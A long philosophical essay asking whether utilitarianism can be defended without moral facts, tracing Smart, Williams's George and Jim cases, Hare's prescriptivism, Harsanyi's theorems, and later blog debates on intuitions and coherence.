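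When Smart wrote the first edition, he thought that anyone who rejected utilitarianism must be hard-hearted, confused, religious or stuck in traditional ways of thinking. By 1973 the sheriff case had made him less sure. He still had some tendency to test his feelings about cases against his general principle, but also some tendency to test the principle against his feelings. He suggested that people's moral feelings may be partly chaotic, and that perhaps no system could satisfy everybody, or even one man in all his moods. This is a serious admission because Smart bases his theory on attitudes. A realist who feels horror at the sheriff's act can say that the horror is mistaken, but for Smart it is another of his own attitudes, which his theory leaves out.

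Smart's later answer was to rank the attitudes. *Benevolence as an over-riding attitude* (1977) had already put the idea in its title, and in the 1984 book Smart explains how such an attitude works, using an account from D. H. Monro. One desire is higher than another if part of having it is being disposed to strengthen or weaken the other. A student who wants to be a surgeon feels repugnance at cutting into flesh and sets out to overcome it. Her wish to be a surgeon is the higher desire, even when the repugnance is stronger. An overriding attitude in this sense is the one that is strongest during quiet reflection. So a benevolent person may feel sick at what the sheriff does and, like the student, regard that feeling as something to overcome.

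This is a believable picture of some people, and it explains how a utilitarian can be moved by an objection without giving in to it. But it doesn't show that benevolence should be the highest attitude. Smart says that respect for people's autonomy could be the basis of another system of ethics, and even that egoism could be somebody's highest principle. A judge might notice that sympathy for victims tempts her to convict on thin evidence, and train herself to resist it for the sake of justice. In her, justice is a higher attitude than benevolence. Smart has no grounds for telling her that this order is wrong, because he thinks nobody can justify an ultimate attitude. Justifying it would mean showing that it served some further attitude, and then it would not be ultimate.

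### George and Jim

In his essay, which is not a point-by-point reply to Smart, Williams wanted readers to ask whether they accept a utilitarian's way of looking at a question, as well as whether they like the answer. He gives two examples.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His poor health limits the jobs he could manage. His wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does, and that if he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research more zealously. The older man is making the offer partly because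 he worries about this other chemist. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

Jim is on a botanical expedition when he walks into the square of a small South American town. Soldiers have lined up 20 inhabitants against a wall. The captain says he picked them at random and is about to have them shot to discourage protests against the government. He offers Jim, as an honoured visitor, the privilege of shooting one of them, and will then free the other 19. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all 20. Jim has no chance of seizing a gun and saving everyone. The prisoners and the other villagers are begging him to accept.

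Williams thinks a utilitarian must find it obvious that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. He thinks the first answer is wrong. He supposes that the second is probably right, but denies that it is obvious or that adding up the deaths is enough to establish it.

Williams's complaint starts with what he calls negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do. On this view, if Jim refuses, he is as responsible for the 20 deaths as if he had fired the shots. Williams replies that Jim would not make Pedro shoot anybody. Pedro has his own intentions, and Jim's refusal would only leave Pedro free to carry them out.

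Williams thinks a utilitarian can't soften the verdict by counting how bad Jim will feel afterwards. If shooting is right before we count his guilt, then the guilt is a mistake by utilitarian standards, and in any case it is one man's misery against 19 lives. To Jim, his reluctance expresses the thought that killing this man would be wrong. He doesn't experience it as an unpleasant sensation like nausea, as an adviser might imply by calling it self-indulgent squeamishness. Williams adds in a footnote that the connection between feelings and moral views must be even closer on Smart's view. If moral judgements express attitudes, Jim cannot set aside his feelings and then consult his moral views, because those views largely consist of the feelings.

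The objection about integrity extends this from feelings to whole lives. A utilitarian wants people to succeed in their projects, so she needs them to have projects other than utilitarianism, or she would have nothing to promote. Some of these are tastes that a person can drop without much loss. Others are what Williams calls commitments, to a person, a cause or a career, and a man may have built his life around one of them. If other people's plans happen to outweigh it, he is supposed to treat it as one satisfaction among many and give it up. Williams calls this an attack on the man's integrity "in the most literal sense", because it separates what he does from the convictions that make his actions his own. The objection applies even if utilitarians count the pain of giving up a commitment, because George may still have to take the job once they have counted it.

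### Why should benevolence come first?

Sidgwick would have told George that, from the point of view of the universe, his commitment counts for no more than anyone else's. Smart has given up that answer. On his theory, George's benevolence and his hatred of chemical weapons are both George's own attitudes, and it is not clear why his benevolence should override his hatred.

The most promising answer is that George presumably hates these weapons because of what they do to people. If so, the older chemist is appealing to that same concern when he says that the research will go more slowly with George in the post, and George would serve his own cause worse by refusing. Williams raises a similar point about Jim when he asks how far a person's objection to killing people is just an application of an objection to their being killed. This may be why so many readers think that Jim should shoot. But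 George may also object to making such weapons himself, and slowing the research doesn't address that objection.

Utilitarians can say that benevolence gives people good reason to have commitments and to leave those commitments alone most of the time. Williams allows that people who are thoroughly involved in something outside themselves may be happier, and less likely to break down or kill themselves. A benevolent person would then want George to find weapons work hard to stomach, much as Smart would rather live among squeamish sheriffs. This answers the complaint that a utilitarian must spend his life calculating, but utilitarians would still have to judge that George, though a good man, does the wrong thing if he refuses the job. Williams also warns that utilitarians who use this kind of argument too freely end up with hardly any utilitarianism left.

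A commitment can't deserve protection just because it is deep, since Pedro may have built his life around the army. Most readers want to defend George's integrity but not Pedro's because they share George's opinion of chemical weapons. So we need a way to decide which commitments deserve protection, and their effect on other people is an obvious test. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats integrity as a general excuse, though Williams does not. But the judge who puts justice above sympathy can also tell George from Pedro without adding up anybody's welfare, because Pedro shoots people who have done nothing to deserve it.

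Finally, a follower of Smart can argue that if moral judgements express attitudes, so does "benevolence should come first", and nobody can settle the matter from outside all attitudes. A utilitarian then doesn't need to give George a neutral proof. Williams has none for the other side either, and he later argued that people have reasons only through what they already care about. On that view, the integrity objection also has a different force for the nurse who gives away a third of her salary, because she has built her life around other people's welfare. If the utilitarian calculation goes against one of her smaller projects, she would lose her integrity by keeping it, since her deepest commitment requires her to give it up.

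George may not be like her. If he finds on reflection that he wants above all for fewer people to die from these weapons, he should take the job. If he cares more about having no part in making them, Smart can describe the victims vividly and hope he changes his mind.

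## Can logic or rational choice lead to utilitarianism without moral facts?

Smart could only describe the victims to George and hope that this persuaded him. R. M. Hare thought the logic of words like "ought" could provide a stronger argument, and the economist John Harsanyi thought the theory of rational choice could. Neither relied on moral facts. Their arguments come close to establishing utilitarianism, but only for people who already agree to think impartially, and each needs at least one further moral assumption. *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), a collection that mostly criticises utilitarianism, opens with a reprinted essay by each of them.

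### Hare and the bicycle

Hare's theory, universal prescriptivism, says that moral judgements have two logical features. First, they are prescriptive, meaning they tell people what to do. A man who dislikes looking at the sea can agree that a hotel faces the sea and still stay elsewhere. But if he agrees that it is the better hotel and then picks the one across the road at the same price, Hare thinks he didn't mean what he said. He thinks "ought" works the same way. Most people would say they sometimes fail to do what they sincerely think they ought to. Hare replied that people who fail in this way either cannot do it or are using "ought" in a weakened sense.

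Second, moral judgements are universalizable. If two situations differ only in who occupies which position, I contradict myself by judging them differently. A universal judgement can be as detailed as I like. "Never kill except in self-defence" is as universal as "Never kill", but "Everyone except me should repay debts" is not universal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* recounts an early use of these two features. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. If B just decides to imprison A, logic does not constrain him. But if B says that he *ought* to imprison A, he commits himself to the view that C ought to imprison B, which he is unlikely to want.

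In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare argued that the same features lead to a utilitarianism that measures welfare by satisfied preferences. In his example, a driver can park only by moving somebody's bicycle. Hare gives no numbers, but suppose I am the driver, my desire to park has a strength of 5, and the owner's desire to have his bicycle left alone has a strength of 2.

1. If I say that I ought to move the bicycle, I must also say that someone ought to move it in the case where I am the owner and have the owner's preferences.
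2. To judge that case, I have to know what it is like to be the owner, including how much he minds. Hare thinks that once I fully know this, I acquire a new preference of my own, also with a strength of 2, that the bicycle should stay where it is if I am ever in the owner's position.
3. The conflict is now between two of my own preferences, 5 against 2. I settle it as I would any other conflict between things I want, and the stronger preference wins. So I ought to move the bicycle.
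4. The owner starts with his 2, acquires my 5, and reaches the same conclusion.

Now suppose there are three bicycles, and each owner minds with a strength of 2. I acquire three new preferences, which total 6 and outweigh my 5, so I should leave the bicycles alone. This is the utilitarian sum, and I have reached it using only the facts, my own preferences and the meaning of "ought". Hare adds that the preferences should be those people would have if they were clear-headed and well informed.

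### Where does equal weight come from?

Hare says that universalizability requires us to give equal weight to equal preferences. Gale objects in *Hare's Error* that universalizability requires only that we treat like cases alike. Suppose I think drivers' preferences should count double. In the case of the three bicycles, this gives 10 for moving them against 6 for leaving them, so I move them. I can apply this rule to everyone, as long as I also accept it on days when I cycle. Gale points out that Rawls's rule of giving priority to the worst off passes the same test.

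Hare can fairly answer that I would stop prescribing double weight for drivers once I had taken on the cyclists' preferences at full strength. But then the equal weight comes from the second step of the argument, in which I acquire other people's preferences, and not from universalizability.

Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, asks why preferences should be what matters. Someone might instead judge acts by whether God can accept them. That standard applies to everyone and tells people what to do, so the logic of "ought" doesn't rule it out. Hare would treat the believer's view as a preference and weigh it by its strength, like everyone else's. The believer will think this misses the point, because she doesn't claim that God's standard matters in proportion to how strongly she wants people to follow it. Hare himself insisted that no "ought" follows from an "is",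 and Munzer infers that facts and logic alone shouldn't yield a moral doctrine as definite as utilitarianism.

The third step also needs defending. When I give up a lie-in to catch a train, I lose the sleep but get the journey, whereas when the bicycle's owner loses, somebody else gains. Sen and Williams complain that individuals count in utilitarianism no more than individual petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption. Hare's argument does not answer this complaint, since it starts by treating everyone's preferences as if they belonged to one person.

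### The amoralist

The amoralist makes no moral judgements. He moves the bicycle because he wants to park, and never says that he ought to. Hare admits that his argument doesn't apply to this man. Hare appeals instead to self-interest, arguing that people who grow up with decent moral principles usually do better for themselves, though he grants that morality doesn't always benefit the person who follows it. The amoralist does give something up, since he can't consistently complain that anyone has wronged him, even when someone moves his own bicycle, but he may not mind.

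Someone less extreme than the amoralist poses a harder problem for Hare. Suppose she invents the word "shmought", which works exactly like "ought" except that speakers can make exceptions for themselves. The meaning of "ought" gives her no reason to use it instead of "shmought". Philosophers call this the shmoralising objection, and Elstein, who defends most of Hare's theory, thinks the theory needs a better foundation to meet it. Elstein follows Kant in arguing that universalizability comes from being an agent, which nobody can opt out of. This argument would also answer the amoralist if it worked, but its conclusion is much more ambitious than Hare's, and it is hard to see what mistake the orchid-breeder makes when he deliberates carefully about compost and ignores his neighbours.

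### The fanatic

The fanatic does make moral judgements, and accepts them even when they go against him. Hare's example is a Nazi who says that all Jews should die, including himself if he turns out to be a Jew. In 1963 Hare conceded that such a person could escape the argument, but he later changed his mind. His reply depends on how much the Nazi cares.

If the Nazi's desire outweighs the combined desires of all his victims, Hare's theory implies that the Nazi should get what he wants. Hare accepts this, but says that no real Nazi ever had such a strong desire. If 100 victims each want to live with a strength of 1,000, the Nazi's desire would need a strength of more than 100,000.

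Now suppose the Nazi's desire is of ordinary strength, but he gives no weight to what the victims want. Hare thinks this is impossible for anyone who thinks clearly. He argues that fully imagining being one of the victims requires acquiring that victim's preferences, which would outweigh the Nazi's own.

The blog post *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) argues that this reply confuses what the Nazi would want if he were a Jew with what he now wants to happen in that case. He can admit that if he were a Jew, he would want to live, but it doesn't follow that he now wants to live if he is a Jew. Most of us reason as he does about some of our own possible preferences. If I became a racist, I would want people to act on my racist views, but I now want somebody to talk me out of them if that happens. An update to the post adds that Hare knew the difference but thought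 that anyone who fully appreciated what he would want in the other position would come to want it now.

Hare's view is plausible for pain. If someone says that he has vividly imagined burning his hand but doesn't care at all whether it happens, he probably hasn't imagined it. Beliefs and ambitions are different, because I can imagine wanting to win at Waterloo as badly as Napoleon did and still be glad that he lost. So the Nazi may have to feel some horror at the victims' suffering, but he can regard their opposition to Nazism as a mistake.

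Peter Singer suggested that non-cognitivists have a further argument against the fanatic. If non-cognitivism is true, no ideal is objectively better than any other preference, so the fanatic has no grounds for putting his ideal first. The blog post replies that preferences then don't need grounds. I think this is right, and that the lack of moral facts weakens Hare's argument most here, because he can tell the Nazi that hardly anyone shares his preferences but not that they are false.

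### Two levels of moral thinking

Many people would reject any theory on which a Nazi ought to get his way if he wants it strongly enough. Hare replied that our moral intuitions are not built for such cases. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking and thought we should each move between them.

At the critical level, a person has all the facts, plenty of time and no bias, and works out which act would satisfy preferences most. Hare compares someone who could always think this way to an archangel. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned growing up, such as "Keep your promises". Critical thinking is used to choose which of these principles people should learn. The best ones lead to good results when ordinary people accept them, in situations they actually meet.

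A principle that allows adultery when a marriage is already breaking up might do more good than a flat ban if everybody followed it accurately. But a would-be seducer will convince himself that every marriage he encounters is breaking up, so a critical thinker may recommend the flat ban. In the same way, Hare can favour squeamish sheriffs, as Smart did.

Hare didn't want these principles to be mere rules of thumb, because people drop those as soon as they are tempted. A person should feel bad about breaking a good principle, even when she is right to break it. Bernard Williams thought that nobody could see a promise as binding and also see their sense of being bound as a device for satisfying preferences. Hare answered that a commander in battle can think about tactics, the overall aim of victory and the principles of war at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out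 that this analogy fits rules of thumb better than principles that are painful to break. Still, a nurse can hate the thought of betraying a patient's confidence and also know why hospitals have rules about confidentiality, though knowing the reason may weaken the feeling.

Hare's two levels of moral thinking help him answer critics who use fantastic cases to show that utilitarianism has terrible results, but they don't help him show that utilitarianism follows from the logic of "ought". If it did, even a rare fanatic could not consistently accept Hare's premises and reject the conclusion.

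### Daskal's narrower argument

Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, tries to save part of Hare's argument by weakening it. He focuses on what people would prescribe rather than everything they would prefer, and he thinks I have to adopt the prescriptions I would make in another person's position only if I think they rest on a sound grasp of what matters. I can therefore ignore what I would prescribe if I became a racist. And if a woman's upbringing has taught her that her own interests hardly count, I may have to give them more weight than she does.

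Daskal doesn't claim that this establishes utilitarianism. It does limit what people can consistently judge, because a driver who thinks the cyclist's objection is sensible cannot simply set it aside. However, I now need a view about what matters before I can decide whose prescriptions to take on. The Nazi has such a view too, and he will say that his victims' prescriptions are misguided.

Daskal thinks his argument can support a larger case for utilitarianism that draws on Harsanyi and the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Suppose a walker complains about losing her path. The council might tell her that she would have agreed to buy the hearing aids if she had not known whether she would be a walker or a deaf resident. This reply works only if she should care what she would have agreed to, which Daskal's argument is meant to show.

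### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi asks us to imagine a millionaire who prefers capitalism to socialism because capitalism has made him a millionaire. His preference may be reasonable, but nobody would call it a moral judgement. To make one, Harsanyi says, the millionaire has to choose as if he had an equal chance of being anyone in either society.

Harsanyi then applies the standard theory of rational choice under risk, under which a rational person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest sum. If there are three people, the chooser has a one-in-three chance of being each of them. Suppose policy A gives them utilities of 9, 5 and 1, and B gives them 6, 6 and 4. A is worth 5 to the chooser and B is worth 5⅓, so the chooser picks B. These figures are the policies' average utilities. For a fixed population,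 the policy with the highest average also has the highest total utility, so the chooser ranks the policies as a utilitarian would.

Rawls later used a similar thought experiment and got a different answer, because he thought people who didn't know their own position should judge a society by its worst position. Suppose policy C gives 12, 5 and 2. Its average is 6⅓, so Harsanyi's chooser prefers it to B. Under Rawls's rule, B is better because its worst-off person gets 4 instead of 2. Harsanyi thought this rule was irrational, since following it would mean rejecting an enormous gain for many people to spare one person a tiny loss. Rawls avoided numerical probabilities, so the two disagree partly about how to describe the choice. Giving the chooser an equal chance of being each person already counts people equally, and someone who doesn't want to count people equally has no reason to imagine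 the choice.

Harsanyi didn't deny this. In a 1958 article he described moral rules as hypothetical imperatives, as Philippa Foot later did for different reasons. These rules apply to people only if they want to act as an impartial and sympathetic observer would recommend. He thought that everyone has personal preferences, which favour themselves and their families, and moral preferences, which guide them in the "possibly very rare" moments when they make themselves be impartial. The nurse has more of these moments than most people. She can use Harsanyi's argument to work out how to be impartial, but it gives the orchid-breeder no reason to become impartial.

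### The aggregation theorem

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all took it for granted that we should add up people's welfare. Harsanyi gave an argument for adding. In 1955 he published a theorem that reaches a sum without any imaginary observer. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it in terms of what is better for each person and what is better overall. It has three premises:

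1. For each person, the ranking of risky prospects as better or worse for that person follows the standard theory of rational choice.
2. The ranking of prospects as better or worse overall follows the same theory.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

From these it follows that we can measure how good an outcome is overall by a weighted sum:

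W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + ... + aₙuₙ

Here W is the overall value of the outcome, u₁ is its utility for the first person, and a₁ is the first person's weight, a positive number.

A small case shows why the premises lead to a sum. Two children, Ann and Ben, can share a treat, which gives each a utility of 5, or one of them can have all of it, which gives that child 10 and the other 0. If they toss a coin for it, each has an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 5. The coin toss is therefore as good as sharing for each of them and, by the third premise, as good overall. By the second premise, the value of the coin toss is halfway between the value of Ann having everything and the value of Ben having everything. The value of sharing must be halfway between them too, so sharing gets no extra value for being more equal. If you apply the same reasoning to every possible gamble, only a weighted sum fits.

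An egalitarian will object that sharing is better because the coin toss is certain to leave one child with nothing. As Greaves notes, people who think equality of welfare is valuable in itself have a principled reason to reject the third premise. The premise looks harmless, but it rules out their view. A follower of Smart can ask who is better off with sharing, since neither child has any reason to prefer it before the toss. That is a good question for someone whose morality starts from benevolence, but someone who also cares about fairness will say that an outcome can be better without being a better prospect for anyone.

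### Does the theorem add up welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that Harsanyi's utilities may not measure welfare. They are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which we work out from how a person ranks gambles. Suppose welfare comes in definite amounts, and Ann is cautious. She thinks 25 units for certain are as good for her as an even chance of 100 or nothing. Her utility for 25 units must then be halfway between her utilities for 0 and 100. This holds if her utility is the square root of her welfare, which gives utilities of 0, 5 and 10 for 0, 25 and 100 units.

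Suppose Ben is just like Ann and their utilities have equal weight. In one outcome, Ann has 100 units of welfare and Ben has none. In another, they have 36 each. A utilitarian should choose the first, because it contains more welfare (100 units against 72). But the utilities add up to 10 in the first and 12 in the second, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the second higher. On this view, Harsanyi's proof concerns sums of utilities rather than the sums of welfare that utilitarianism is about.

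Harsanyi replied that the risks people will take to get something show how much it matters to them. Greaves, who calls the objection "a semantic storm in a teacup", has a deeper reply. The objection depends on welfare already coming in definite amounts, so that 100 units really are four times as much as 25. But she argues that before decision theory, the meanings of words like "welfare" and "happiness" didn't settle what would make one gain four times as large as another. There were several ways to put numbers on how well a life goes, and Harsanyi was free to pick one.

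This reply is strong if welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, as Hare thought. It is weaker against someone who thinks welfare is pleasure, because that person can say that two hours of the same steady pleasure contain twice as much as one, whatever gambles people would accept. A utilitarian who doesn't believe in moral truth doesn't have to find out which total really matters, so she can choose her measure of welfare according to which of the two outcomes she would prefer for Ann and Ben.

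### Comparing one person with another

Even if utility does measure welfare, the theorem doesn't say how one person's scale compares with another's. A utility scale is like a temperature scale, which can start at any point and use degrees of any size. If we double all the first person's numbers, they still describe exactly the same preferences, including preferences about gambles. But doubling them reverses the ranking of policies A and B:

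| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Original scales | 9 + 5 + 1 = 15 | 6 + 6 + 4 = 16 |
| First person's scale doubled | 18 + 5 + 1 = 24 | 12 + 6 + 4 = 22 |

Nobody's preferences have changed, and both rankings satisfy all three premises. Doubling the first person's scale has the same effect as doubling that person's weight. The theorem implies that some weights exist but doesn't specify them. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, held that the weights can have an objective basis if we know enough about the people involved, but otherwise depend on value judgements.

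Harsanyi and Hare compared people in much the same way. As Munzer explains Hare's version, I imagine being put immediately into another person's position, with that person's preferences, and ask what I would prefer. I can then compare two people by comparing two preferences of my own. This works well enough when the difference is large. For example, nearly anyone would rather be a walker without a smooth path than a deaf person without a hearing aid.

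It works less well in closer cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one person who feels like doing something but, for no compelling reason, doesn't do it, and another who does it without noticing any desire to. There may be no answer to which of them wanted to do it more. Imagining being each of them in turn doesn't help, because I still have to decide whether to go by what people feel or by what they do.

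We could avoid relying on imagination by scoring everyone's worst option 0 and everyone's best option 1. But with only two options, this becomes a majority vote. The first person prefers A and the other two prefer B, so B wins by 2 to 1. By the same head count, we would resurface the park's path, however little the walkers care about it. Choosing a scale therefore partly means choosing how much each person counts.

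The nurse will happily choose to give everyone the same weight, because she cared about everyone equally before she had heard of Harsanyi. But a racist who gives people of his own race a weight of 1 and everyone else one hundredth also satisfies all three premises, so he can be rational in Harsanyi's sense without being impartial.

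## When the theory and a person's intuitions disagree, which should give way?

If logic and rational choice can't make a person impartial, a utilitarian who doesn't believe in moral truth has to start from what she already cares about. That includes her intuitions, the judgements she makes about particular cases without deriving them from a principle. She might adopt utilitarianism because it organizes most of these, but it will eventually conflict with one. The intuition should then give way if she stops endorsing it once she sees where it comes from, or what she would have to give up among the other things she values to keep it. Otherwise the theory should give way, which means it can overrule fewer intuitions than most utilitarians would like.

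### The redundancy problem

The blogger Scott Alexander explained in *Whose Utilitarianism?* (2013) why he was starting to doubt utilitarianism. Before anyone can apply the theory, they have to decide which of people's conflicting desires are their real preferences, and how to add those preferences up. They also have to avoid notorious results such as the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller and very happy one. Alexander thought he could, with enough mathematical ingenuity, devise rules that matched his moral intuitions exactly. But he had hoped for something more objective than his intuitions, and someone with different intuitions could devise different rules.

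Alexander's second doubt comes from a story. You wake from frozen sleep in the far future, where people spend all their time "wireheading", or using a machine to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. At first they felt that something was missing, so they used genetic engineering to remove all their other desires. They can no longer enjoy art, science or love, and they don't want to. You are a brilliant scientist, and you can either build them a better machine or reverse the engineering. A utilitarian should apparently build the machine, since it would give them more pleasure and they want it. Alexander felt strongly that he should reverse the engineering, and noticed that he didn't care what utilitarianism implied when it went against his intuitions.

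He concluded that utilitarianism had appealed to him only because he likes other people to be happy and get what they want. He had thought he was following the rule "do what makes other people happy", but his real rule was "do what I like". This is the redundancy problem. If a person follows the theory only when it agrees with her intuitions, she is deciding every case by intuition and doesn't need the theory.

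Alexander had never thought that anyone could prove utilitarianism, but he had expected that accepting it would be enough to give him an elegant system that matched his intuitions and that other people could also settle on. Instead he had to "enter in all my moral intuitions by hand". He compared this to finding a tablet at the centre of the galaxy that listed all his moral beliefs, then learning that he had written it himself, launched it into space and made himself forget. The tablet wouldn't prove his beliefs in either case, but he would be glad to find it, and much less glad once he learned that he had written it.

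Alexander is left with the aim of making the world as much like his own ideal as possible. He can still condemn Hitler and fight him, because his ideal world has no Hitler in it. But Hitler was also trying to make the world match an ideal, and an outside observer with no desires of her own couldn't rank one man above the other. A commenter called Charlie replied that such an observer lacks moral faculties, which doesn't make her a perfect judge. He is partly right, since someone who can't taste anything can't rank two cooks, and that isn't the cooks' fault. Still, most people want their verdict on Hitler to be more than a matter of taste. If there is no moral truth, every moral outlook has this problem, so it is no reason to prefer intuitions to utilitarianism.

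### A contract nobody signs

Alexander proposed agreement as a substitute for objectivity. Suppose Alice and Bob share all their values but both want a certain pie, and they fight whenever it appears. If the fights are bloody enough, they will soon agree to split it. Now suppose Alice builds abortion clinics, which Bob burns down, and Bob builds churches, which Alice burns down. If they can trust each other, each will promise to leave the other's buildings alone. A billion people divided between Alice's views and Bob's could never negotiate such a treaty. But they could do fairly well if each of them imagined the contract they would all sign with perfect coordination, and then kept to it.

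Alexander expected the contract to treat people equally. If 60% of Alice's side own guns and 40% of Bob's side do, purely selfish negotiators would give Alice's side better terms. Real people might not do so if enough of them on both sides believe in respecting everyone's preferences. Alexander assumed that most people's intuitive morality is basically utilitarian, and jokingly marked the claim "citation needed".

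The contract doesn't cover everyone. Alexander says that people are in "moral communion", a term he borrows from the study of churches, if they agree enough to gain more from compromising than they lose. Nearly all of humanity may be in a weak communion, such as "I won't kill you if you don't kill me", and people who share a culture may be in a stronger one. He would make no contract with the wireheaders, because he wants to destroy their society and rebuild it.

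This does little to solve the redundancy problem. Alexander decides who is in his communion by consulting the same intuitions that the contract was supposed to constrain. Another commenter, Gilbert, noted that the wireheaders have no chance of winning a fight, and that Alexander might be keener on a contract if they did. And if the outside observer sees that humanity divides into Nazis and everyone else, she still has to decide which group she prefers. The contract may give people with different values a reason to follow shared rules, but it doesn't show how one person should resolve her own conflicting intuitions.

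### How a theory can correct its user

The redundancy problem depends on the mistaken inference that a theory resting on my intuitions adds nothing to them. A family's budget rests entirely on what the family wants, but it can still show them that they can't afford both a new car and a holiday. Alexander saw part of this. His first impulse might be to buy a new car, but on reflection he might find that he would rather other people were happy, and start researching charities. So he can be wrong about what he wants. This is a small example of the reflective equilibrium that Rawls thought Sidgwick was seeking.

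Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, defends this kind of correction in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008). He agrees that morality can only start from intuitions. But people also have intuitions about how to handle their intuitions, such as that the wording of a question shouldn't change the answer. Someone who keeps all her reactions to particular cases and ignores these more general intuitions will contradict herself.

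Many of Yudkowsky's examples come from psychology. People would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. In another study, which he quotes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, people could contribute to treatment for a group of eight sick children or for one child from the group. The amount needed was the same, but people gave far more for the single child. Probably one child holds people's attention better than eight do, and their feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of children. This is more plausible than the idea that one child's recovery is worth less when seven others recover too. There are more than a billion other children in the world, and nobody thinks that their good health makes it pointless to cure this one. Whatever the exact size of the effect, most people who notice this reaction in themselves will want to correct it, because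 they never believed that helping seven more children was bad.

Suppose a health official spends $1 million on a programme that saves 2 lives, when another programme would save 10 for the same amount. She has met the patients in the first programme and would hate to close it. But if she values all 12 lives equally, she should move the money, because 8 more people would live. She doesn't need a moral fact to see this. Her current choice is inconsistent with valuing the lives equally, because she spends $500,000 per life saved in one programme but won't spend $100,000 per life in the other.

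Real gaps can be larger. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) compared 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. Figures published by the NCPA, an American think tank, put the cost of each year of life saved at $158,000 for heart transplants and $5.4 million for controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants. The country spent $2.8 million a year on these emission controls. Spent on transplants, and with enough donor hearts, that money would have saved about 18 years of life instead of about half a year. The country spent its money as if people near phosphorus plants mattered 34 times as much as heart patients, which hardly anyone believes. More recently, Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life* reported very large differences between health programmes, and gave the example of one charity that saves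 2 lives per million dollars and another that saves 200.

Some people object to putting a price on life. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes an experiment about a hospital administrator who can save a five-year-old boy with a liver transplant, but only by spending $1 million that the hospital could use for other things. People who say that no amount of money is worth more than the boy's life will still drive an extra mile to save $10, at some tiny risk to somebody's life. Yudkowsky grants that a rule without exceptions is harder for governments to abuse. But refusing to compare costs means letting several other children die if the hospital could have saved them with the same $1 million.

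### What coherence leaves open

The health official should move the money because she already values the 12 lives equally. Suppose instead that the first programme is in her own country and the second is abroad, and that she cares six times as much about her compatriots. The 2 lives at home then count for 12 and the 10 abroad count for 10, so she should leave the money where it is. If she uses the same ratio in later decisions, she is as coherent as any utilitarian.

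In the blog post *Why I am not a utilitarian* (2011), the author mostly judges acts by their expected consequences, but thinks it right to value one's mother much more than a random stranger in Mongolia. The author also denies that anyone can add one person's utility to another's, a problem that Harsanyi faced too, and does not accept that enough tiny harms, such as specks of dust in people's eyes, could add up to something worse than one person's torture.

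Yudkowsky argues that we should add up the value of lives, because the value of saving one life here shouldn't depend on how many people are alive on the other side of the planet. Saving three lives is then worth three times as much as saving one. This intuition is attractive, but coherence doesn't require it. An egalitarian may think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off than others. She then has to know how the others are doing, but her preferences don't go in circles.

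Even someone who treats everyone alike can coherently give each extra life less weight than the last. Suppose a second official scores each outcome by the square root of the number of lives saved. Given a choice between saving 4 people for certain and an even chance of saving 10 or nobody, she takes the certain 4, which scores 2. The gamble's average score is only about 1.6, though it saves 5 people on average. Yudkowsky would ask her to think about the long run. Over 100 such choices, the gambles would save about 500 people and the safe options 400. That is a good reply if she will face the choice 100 times and cares about the total. If she faces it only once, her caution may be unwise, but it is still coherent.

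People often defend coherence with the money pump argument. If I prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, someone can charge me a small fee for each swap until I am back where I started with less money. Some writers say theorems prove that anyone who doesn't maximise a consistent utility function will waste resources like this, but *There are no coherence theorems* denies that they prove this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used to like the money pump argument, but in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* (2023) he explains why he now likes it less. People rarely meet anyone running a money pump, and someone who sees one coming can pick an option and stick with it. To become consistent, I also have to give up one of three real preferences, and I may care about each of them more than about the fee.

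The health official's inconsistency is different. It costs 8 lives, and she already wants to save them.

### Keeping the theory for large choices

Richard Ngo doubts that any ethical framework can respect all our cherished intuitions, since humans evolved a jumble of them. In *Utilitarianism and its discontents* (2017), he gives different kinds of intuition different domains:

- Virtues such as honesty and kindness should guide personal relationships. If Ngo's partner made him breakfast in bed for the benefit of society, it wouldn't be nearly as nice.
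- Firm rules, such as those against theft and murder, should guide people's dealings with the rest of society. If everyone could break the rules whenever they expected good results, the result would be chaos.
- Broadly utilitarian reasoning should guide high-stakes choices that the rules don't cover, including choices about which rules to have.

So the official should move her million, but a nurse shouldn't calculate before keeping a patient's secret. The idea resembles Hare's two levels of moral thinking, and Ngo, like Hare, justifies the division by its results.

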